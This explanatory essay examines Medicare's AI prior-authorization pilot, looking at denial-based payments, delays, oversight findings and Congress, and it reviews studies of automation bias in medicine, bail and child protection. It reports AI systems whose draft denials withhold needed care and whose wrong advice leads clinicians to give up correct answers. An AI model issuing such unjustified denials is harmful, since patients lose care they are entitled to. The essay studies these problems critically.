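CMS had some evidence that advance review could cut spending safely. After it began requiring advance approval for five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatments, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. That comparison has no control group. Better evidence comes from an evaluation of advance approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, which found no adverse effect on emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But Medicare's regional claims contractors reviewed those requests, and CMS reimburses their review costs, so the ambulance programme did not test what happens when reviewers earn more by refusing more.

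### From the request to the denial

Suppose Mrs. Dolan had traditional Medicare, lived in Washington and cracked a vertebra, and her radiologist wanted to inject cement into the bone. He could request approval from Virtix Health, the company reviewing such requests in Washington, either directly or through the regional claims contractor. If he treated her first, Virtix would review the claim before Medicare paid it. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, calls doctors' participation "largely involuntary". Before the pilot, contractors manually reviewed less than 1 percent of claims.

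The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Software may approve a request without a person, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency aims for automatic approval wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The companies must apply Medicare's published coverage rules, so they judge whether a patient's record meets written criteria, whereas nH Predict estimates how much care a patient is likely to use.

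EFF says little is known about how the software's algorithms work or what data their developers trained them on, and it asked CMS for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented information. It has published the companies' applications and their agreements with CMS, but in September it still considered important questions about the AI unanswered. Its September account of the records does not report how often a clinician approves a request that the software did not, or how long the clinician spends on each file, though both figures would be useful.

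Patients may also not know who refused their care. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a patient, Magnuson, whose doctors requested a spinal steroid injection three times and were denied each time. After the third denial, he learned that AI had made the decision. Medicare requires a clinician to review denials, so either the company broke that rule or a clinician did review the request and Magnuson had no way to tell how much the review had mattered.

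After a denial, Mrs. Dolan's radiologist could resubmit the request as often as he liked and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. But he could not appeal until he had treated her and billed for the procedure, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. Before treating her, he would have to warn her in writing that Medicare would probably not pay. Medicare would also refuse related charges for the same procedure. Medicare Advantage members can appeal a denial before treatment, so in this respect the pilot gives patients less protection than those private plans.

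### What a denial is worth

CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, so an approval earns nothing. To calculate the payment for a denial, CMS multiplies that share by the region's average payment for that kind of claim over the previous year, then reduces the result by the percentage of such claims that its contractors used to deny. EFF puts the share at up to 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. If the average payment were $3,000 and contractors had previously denied 3 percent of such claims, a company with a 20 percent share would earn 0.20 × $3,000 × 0.97, or $582, per denial.

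Several rules limit this incentive. A company receives only one payment for the same patient, service and provider within 120 days, however many times it refuses. It gets nothing if it later approves the request, and it must return the money if the provider wins an appeal. It also pays for reviewing every resubmission. CMS audits a company's decisions and adjusts its pay based on accuracy, speed and the experiences of doctors and patients. In serious cases, the agency can withhold payment or remove the company from the pilot.

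A low quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5 to 10 percent, according to CMS's scoring guide, which EFF obtained. Suppose a company correctly denies 100 requests and could wrongly deny others of the same value. With a 10 percent cut, wrongful denials would still be profitable if at least 12 of them stood, and with a 5 percent cut, six would be enough. The threat of removal may deter a company more than the cut does, if CMS is willing to lose the only reviewer in a state.

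The rule that takes back payment after an appeal is probably weaker still, because a provider can appeal only after performing a procedure that Medicare has already indicated it will not cover, and many will not take that risk. The formula also pays a company the same amount whether a doctor agrees with the refusal or gives up. The inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage showed that the absence of an appeal is poor evidence that a denial was correct.

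CMS pays companies only for requests it can count, so they do not profit when review discourages doctors from submitting requests. Medicare keeps all the savings from this deterrence, known as the sentinel effect. The contracts are therefore less risky than ones that let a reviewer keep everything it saves, but companies still have a reason to prefer a request they can refuse to one that is never submitted.

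### What the records show

The figures on denials come from status reports that the claims contractors sent to CMS. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), EFF's account of the first release, reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix denied more requests than it approved. In fiscal year 2024, traditional Medicare denied about 23 percent of requests under its older, shorter list of services requiring prior authorization.

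These numbers do not show how many patients went without treatment, because a doctor may resubmit a request several times and one patient could account for several denials. A high denial rate also does not prove that reviewers were wrong, since CMS chose procedures that it thought doctors often misused. CMS's audits of the companies' decisions should help settle this, but Cohen's account includes no audit results.

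The delays are easier to judge because CMS had set a deadline. January data for two companies show that many requests waited longer than 72 hours, and one status report mentions a request left unanswered for 83 days. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces the second release, which includes warning letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The table is based on Hanson's Newsweek article about the letters, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

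| Company and state | CMS's complaint | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal, due on 5 January, was still not working by an extended deadline of 5 February | No written reply in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | It had joined a month late, the faults were technical, and it met deadlines as of 28 February |
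| Virtix, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |

CMS questions the denials themselves only in its letter to Virtix. By late June CMS had also ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines. Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called that order the agency's first acknowledgment of the pilot's failures. The October release shows that CMS had been complaining to the companies privately for months.

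EFF opposes the programme's incentives and chose which pages to highlight, so its account may focus too much on the worst cases. But its information about deadlines, backlogs and warnings comes from CMS and its contractors, who had little reason to exaggerate.

### How patients fared

In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals about the pilot. Approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete, according to a report from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office. Hospitals also said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* notes that the 16 hospitals belong to only three hospital systems. Both the association and Cantwell are critics of the pilot, and the survey provides little evidence about the other five states because all the hospitals dealt with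 Virtix. Still, the long waits are consistent with CMS telling Virtix that it was missing deadlines.

Doctors elsewhere described patients in pain. In a March survey about Innovaccer, one wrote of watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited for an answer about cement injections. A New Jersey physician said one of her patients went to the hospital for more expensive care before approval came through, according to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Doctors who fill in a feedback form are more likely to have complaints, and no one has checked what happened to these patients afterwards.

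Such delays can harm patients even though the value of the procedures is uncertain. If cement injections help mainly in the first weeks after a fracture, as the 2016 trial suggests, patients who wait four to eight weeks would miss the period in which treatment might work. A prompt refusal would at least let the patient and doctor try something else.

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study by researchers from Brown and the University of Minnesota. They used electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026 to compare use of the listed services in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15 percent fewer spinal steroid injections than the trend elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other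 services studied. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

Some of the missing procedures may have been refused or postponed, and others may never have been requested. Patients may also have gone elsewhere. An Oklahoma cattle farmer told Tahir he might travel to Kansas for treatment, which would lower the count in a pilot state and raise it in the comparison group. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

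Data from Ohio could help explain the fall. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. If it did so, Ohio's doctors faced paperwork and delay but few refusals, much as in Rosenberg's trial of sham reviews. A decline in Ohio as large as Washington's would suggest that refusals caused little of the fall. The published summary combines the six states, so it can't be used to compare them.

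CMS plans to monitor emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths, as well as signs that the original problem persists, such as new prescriptions for pain medication. Those signs matter most here because back pain rarely leads to a hospital stay or death.

### A rushed launch and a flawed design

CMS named the companies on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before the pilot began. Innovaccer warned the agency that it had not fully tested its software, blaming changing requirements and a lack of time, but CMS kept the start date. In April Innovaccer was still building or testing some features. Broken portals, blank letters and unsent decisions are launch failures that a company can fix without any change in the pilot's rules. Genzeon and Zyter said they had largely fixed theirs by the spring. The narrowing gap in the use of services is also consistent with a troubled start, although doctors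 may simply have learned what to put in a request.

Innovaccer's experience in Ohio suggests that the payment system did not cause all the delays. A company that approves every request earns nothing, yet doctors there complained of waits lasting weeks. A reviewer paid a flat fee could have had delays just as bad at launch.

Even if every portal worked, companies would still earn money only from refusals, the quality adjustment would still be small, and providers would still have to treat a patient before they could appeal. CMS can penalise a company that misses the three-day deadline, but the patient keeps waiting. Approving any request that goes unanswered for three days would make Medicare and the company bear the consequences of delay instead of the patient. Medicare would probably pay for some unnecessary procedures, but these are elective services that it covered without advance review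 until this year.

CMS has proposed easing some of the burden through "gold carding", which would let doctors skip review for a while if the companies approve at least 90 percent of their requests. This would reward careful doctors, but it depends on the companies making sound decisions. A doctor who treats suitable patients in a state where the reviewer refuses half of all requests might never qualify.

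It is unclear whether Virtix's high denial rate came from the launch or the design. Unfinished software, incomplete requests from doctors new to the process, strict but correct reading of the rules, and a desire for more revenue could all have raised it. CMS could find out by having independent physicians review a random sample of each company's denials and approvals. It could also pay one company a fixed fee per review and see whether its decisions differed.

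### Who decides, and what Congress may do

In May 2026 GAO found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from Medicare's contractors to the companies. The contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but the pilot's rules require them to follow the company's decision until someone wins an appeal. If Virtix refuses Mrs. Dolan's request and her radiologist treats her anyway, the contractor must deny the claim.

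GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the pilot was voluntary for the companies and did not change what Medicare covers. GAO answered that doctors in the six states had little choice, and that changing who decides, how they decide and how they are paid could alter the outcome. It did not find that the companies had wrongly refused care, and said the pilot's practical effects were unclear.

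That finding let opponents seek a repeal vote. On 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up the resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The House had not acted on its own version by late July, according to the health technology association WEDI (2026). In June, though, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on federal spending to run the pilot. The committee had also approved a ban in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the spending law passed the following February.

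The 2026 bill stalled as well, and the pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Democrats, who led the repeal effort, take control of both chambers in January, but a law ending the pilot would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

CMS may instead expand the pilot. It has kept the option to add companies, regions and services, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. The document also includes drugs that have no public coverage criteria. Reviewing those drugs would remove one of the pilot's better safeguards, because doctors could no longer check a refusal against a published rule.

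## Do professionals overrule AI advice when they should?

In Medicare's pilot, a clinician must review every refusal, and UnitedHealth says that physicians make its final denials. Such review protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong and then overrule it. Both are less likely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output that one's own check would have shown to be wrong. Researchers measure this bias by mixing false advice with good advice.

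### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7).

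Using the advice was optional, but about 70 percent of the participants used it, NEJM Clinician reports. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. Few clinics would accept a tool that was wrong so often, so the result is better evidence of how much damage a wrong recommendation does than of how often that damage would occur in practice.

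Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

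Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used advice containing errors the AI made itself instead of planted ones. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources of an AI system called CORA and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows where the gain came from.

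| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians took CORA's correct advice 64 percent of the time when they had started out wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice 65 percent of the time when they had started out right. They still changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

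The citations affected both kinds of decision. When CORA was wrong and a physician thought at least one source supported its answer, the physician abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no source seemed to support it, physicians did so in only two of 25 cases. But physicians who saw no support also rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases. These groups are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support in the sources. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that citing a guideline in a denial letter makes a reviewer more careful. Explanations may not help much either. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the software displayed a visual explanation, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

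Some trials report very little automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes one in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. They became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in 32 observations, or 0.6 percent, and adopted a wrong AI answer in 12. Both counts come from all observations, including those in which the AI was right. A tool that seldom errs will produce few such cases even if pathologists accept every error. To judge the pathologists, a reader would need to know how often they caught the AI's mistakes.

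### Advice in working clinics

Clinicians seeing real patients may treat advice differently from volunteers answering test questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that helps prepare patients for specialist visits. Researchers who tried to tell from physicians' notes who had received the chatbot's help did little better than chance. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the software, though their notes would also look alike if they had ignored it.

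The largest live tests took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, where an AI adviser comments on a clinician's work during the visit and the clinician decides what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the adviser made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, and the clinics' safety reports included no case in which the advice actively caused harm.

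Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the effect on patients in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities. ReachMD reports that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treatment plans and notes were better with AI. Failures were so rare that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates.

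### The missing experiment on insurers' reviewers

All these participants were treating or diagnosing patients. No one appears to have published an experiment on the nurses and medical directors who review requests for payers. In January 2026, Stanford researchers wrote that no studies had compared denials, or wrongful denials, in reviews with and without AI (Becker's Payer, *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*). Yet 37 percent of the large insurers in a 2024 survey already used AI for prior authorization, according to the same researchers' policy brief, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026).

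Mello and colleagues suspect that reviewers are especially prone to automation bias. The software often assembles the evidence and writes the summary that a reviewer reads first, and insurers may press reviewers to follow its recommendation. The physicians in the trials had no queue of files and no employer who gained when they agreed with the AI. But medical directors apply written criteria all day and may know them better than a volunteer knows a test case.

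An insurer could largely settle, at little cost, whether its medical directors overrule the software when they should. It could take files that independent physicians had already judged, give each director some with the software's draft decision and some without, and include drafts known to be wrong. If directors approved 90 percent of the necessary stays when they read the files alone but 50 percent after reading a draft denial, the regulator would know that the drafts were leading directors to deny care they would otherwise have approved.

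### Overrides in hiring, bail and child protection

Outside medicine, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire anyone they liked. Among 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who more often passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one hired workers who left sooner and were no faster. The data do not record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test.

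In a large American city, bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial with the help of an algorithm that predicts misconduct, meaning that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judges may overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by deciding at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

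The other ten percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the skilled group is about six people.

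A recommendation can also change decisions without persuading anyone. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the advice can point to it, while one who releases someone against it may have to answer for the decision. A medical director who approves a stay that the software marked for denial is in a similar position.

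Child protection has the most encouraging record. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and uses a model to estimate whether an investigation would end with the child's removal from home (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). The scores shown to hotline workers were sometimes wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

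That study showed that workers could catch errors, but the evidence that children were safer came from a later randomized trial. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child protection workers access to a similar score, from 1 to 20, for a random share of 4,681 cases, and the teams were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided, and concluded that the workers with the score probably did better. This comparison rests on modelling because no agency could legally have run a group without human decisions.

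The child protection teams had advantages that most bail judges lacked. The model used a family's past records, while the teams also had the caller's account of what was happening now. About five people discussed each case together, and their notes suggest that with the score they no longer had to search old files and focused instead on what had changed. Hiring managers and bail judges also had information that the software lacked, but they usually weighed it alone, and most weighed it badly.

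### The case for deferring to AI

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. If AI makes fewer such errors than physicians do, physicians who wrongly override it leave patients worse off, and a rule that lets physicians decide leads to avoidable deaths.

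In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which found that working with AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

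In Chanda's study, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The dermatologists, who were free to disagree with it, were right in 608, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. If one in 100 of their additional errors led to a death, the freedom to disagree would lead to about 50 more deaths per 100,000 decisions.

The same counts show when that freedom is worth having. In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. The physicians took good advice and rejected bad advice at almost the same rate, about 64 percent, so they would end up right in about 64 percent of such disagreements whichever side was usually correct. Accepting every answer is better if the AI is right in more than 64 percent of the disagreements, and ignoring it is better if the AI is right in fewer than 36 percent. Physicians and AI do better together than either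 would alone only between those figures. CORA was right in 78 percent, so accepting all its answers would have been better. CORA ran on a fairly weak model. When it ran on GPT-5, it was right 93 percent of the time on a larger set of questions from the same source.

These tests favour the AI in one respect, because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, so the physician has nothing to add. At the bedside, the physician finds those facts herself. But the bail study is a reason not to assume that people with extra information use it well, and a physician can usually give the AI whatever she finds. The case for deferring to the AI is strong when all the evidence is in an image or a laboratory result.

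### Treating physicians and payers' reviewers

The case for deferring to AI advice depends on the AI being more accurate at something that matters to the patient. Utilization review gives reasons to check whether it is. The relevant questions are who chose the prediction target, who gains from errors, whether the professional sees facts that the model lacks, and whether anyone gets data on the mistakes.

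Suppose Mrs. Dolan's calf starts to hurt a week after her operation, and an AI adviser tells her physician that the likely cause is a strained muscle. The adviser is predicting what is wrong with her leg, which is what both she and her physician would want it to predict. Neither of them gains from a wrong answer, although the adviser's maker might if a drug company paid for it. The physician can feel that the leg is warm and swollen, the kind of fact Meehl meant by a broken leg, and he can enter it and see whether the advice changes. An ultrasound would show within hours whether she has a clot, and the clinic can record whether the advice was wrong.

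Since a scan is cheap and a missed clot can kill, the physician should need much less reason to order a scan against the AI's advice than to skip one it recommends. He could also write down his own diagnosis before he sees the AI's, as Chanda's physicians did. A clinic that kept both diagnoses could learn which of its physicians resemble the skilled bail judges, and for which kinds of cases.

Suppose a medical director receives a draft denial of Mrs. Dolan's nursing stay. The insurer chose what the software behind it predicts. Mello and colleagues warn that training software on an insurer's past decisions assumes its past denials were correct. If 13 percent of those denials were wrong, as the inspector general estimated for Medicare Advantage in 2019, a model that reproduced them perfectly would score 100 percent on the insurer's own test, but 13 percent of its denials would be wrong. The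 insurer also gains when a patient is wrongly denied care.

Unlike the physician at the bedside, an insurer's medical director sees only the file the software used, or a summary the software wrote, and so is unlikely to have information the software lacks. Patients appeal few wrong denials. The insurer also rarely learns what happened to someone it refused, just as a court does not learn how a detained defendant would have behaved. Requiring the director by law to sign the denial does not change this.

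Medical directors could still be worse than good software at applying Medicare's written rules, and if so, patients would be better off with the software. To find out, an insurer would have to train and test the software on decisions by independent physicians who reviewed a random sample of requests. The software's accuracy in matching the insurer's past decisions is not a reason for the medical director to defer to it, let alone for the treating physician to.

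### Utah's staged transfer of authority

Utah is testing a gradual way to give AI a physician's authority. Since October 2026, the state has allowed software from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The software serves adults with non-severe acne and can choose only among preapproved skin treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

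| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Review prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them |
| 3 | Those who follow, until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027 | Review a sample every week |

The pilot compares well with insurers' use of AI in several ways. Patients and the company both want clearer skin, and patients can see within weeks whether they have it. The state's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the software's output causes. By contrast, an insurer that wrongly refuses care under an employer's plan owes only the cost of the treatment. The contract also provides for outside auditors to check the results.

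The pilot's oversight is weaker on the independence of its reviewers and on what their reviews can detect. A company that charges a monthly fee may gain more from a prescription than from telling someone she doesn't need one, and one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is the company's own chief medical adviser. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations. If they saw each recommendation before judging it, automation bias would push that figure up.

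At 96 percent agreement, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, too few to show where the software tends to go wrong. If none of the 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. After 500 patients without serious harm, the limit falls to 0.6 percent, which may be low enough for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, each stage ends after a set number of patients. It would be better to end a stage based on an error threshold, and to return to the earlier stage if the software exceeded it. Physicians could also choose a treatment for each patient in the first stage before seeing the software's choice, which would give the state 100 independent comparisons rather than approvals.

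An earlier Utah pilot shows that a state can wait before removing human review. In January, Fortune (2026) described Doctronic's software as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. But about three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic sends the state an analysis of cases where its software and clinicians disagreed, which few insurers do for coverage decisions. The state had no solid evidence of benefit yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It may therefore loosen supervision before it knows whether patients are better off.

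The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, so the Nolla pilot may also raise the question of whether its software needs approval as a medical device.

### Automating approvals only

A payer can avoid relying on reviewers to overrule AI by letting the software approve requests and leaving every possible denial to a person. Large Medicare Advantage insurers say they already do this. Mello and colleagues propose a stricter version. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that the professional who reviews the remaining requests sees no AI summary or recommendation to deny.

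The last condition matters a great deal. In this invented example, a plan receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet the coverage rules. The software and the reviewer each judge 90 percent of files correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The example also assumes that when the reviewer sees a draft denial first, she keeps correct views and gives up wrong ones at the same rates as Chanda's physicians did.

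| Design | Files a person reads | Needed care refused | Unneeded care approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides everything | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Software approves, and a person reads the rest without advice | 180 | 9 | 19 |
| Software approves, and a person reads the rest after seeing a draft denial | 180 | 38 | 13 |
| Software approves, and a person signs every draft denial | 0 | 90 | 10 |
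| Software denies, and a person reads the rest | 820 | 171 | 1 |

Automating only approvals cuts wrongful refusals from 90 to nine, because both the software and the reviewer have to err before a patient loses needed care. It also cuts reading by more than 80 percent. Showing the reviewer a draft denial eliminates about a third of the gain. Automating only denials increases wrongful refusals, because an error by either the software or the reviewer is enough to refuse care. In practice, automating approvals would help less than these figures suggest, because a file that confuses the software will often confuse the reviewer too.

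The two designs also differ in who discovers the mistakes. A payer that wrongly approves a nursing stay gets the bill, so it has good reason to investigate. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient bears the harm and usually does not appeal. Payers therefore want to correct the errors made by software that can only approve.

The design has drawbacks. It approves nine more unneeded requests per 1,000 than a person would, which is wasteful and, for spinal surgery, also risky for patients. Facilities may learn which phrases trigger automatic approval. Cheaper review could also lead payers to require approval for more kinds of care. A payer that can raise the approval threshold, as EviCore reportedly did, still controls how many patients face a possible refusal.

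Reviewers may also guess what the software concluded, even without a summary, if they see only the requests it would not approve. Withholding advice does not fully prevent automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that gave clinicians no advice when it was unsure, and found less harm overall but more missed cases.

A payer could reduce that problem by mixing some unmarked requests that the software would have approved into the reviewers' files. In the example, adding 60 such files would bring the number they review to 240, still less than a quarter of all requests. Reviewers could no longer assume that every file was a likely denial, and their decisions on the 60 would show how often the software approves care that patients do not need.
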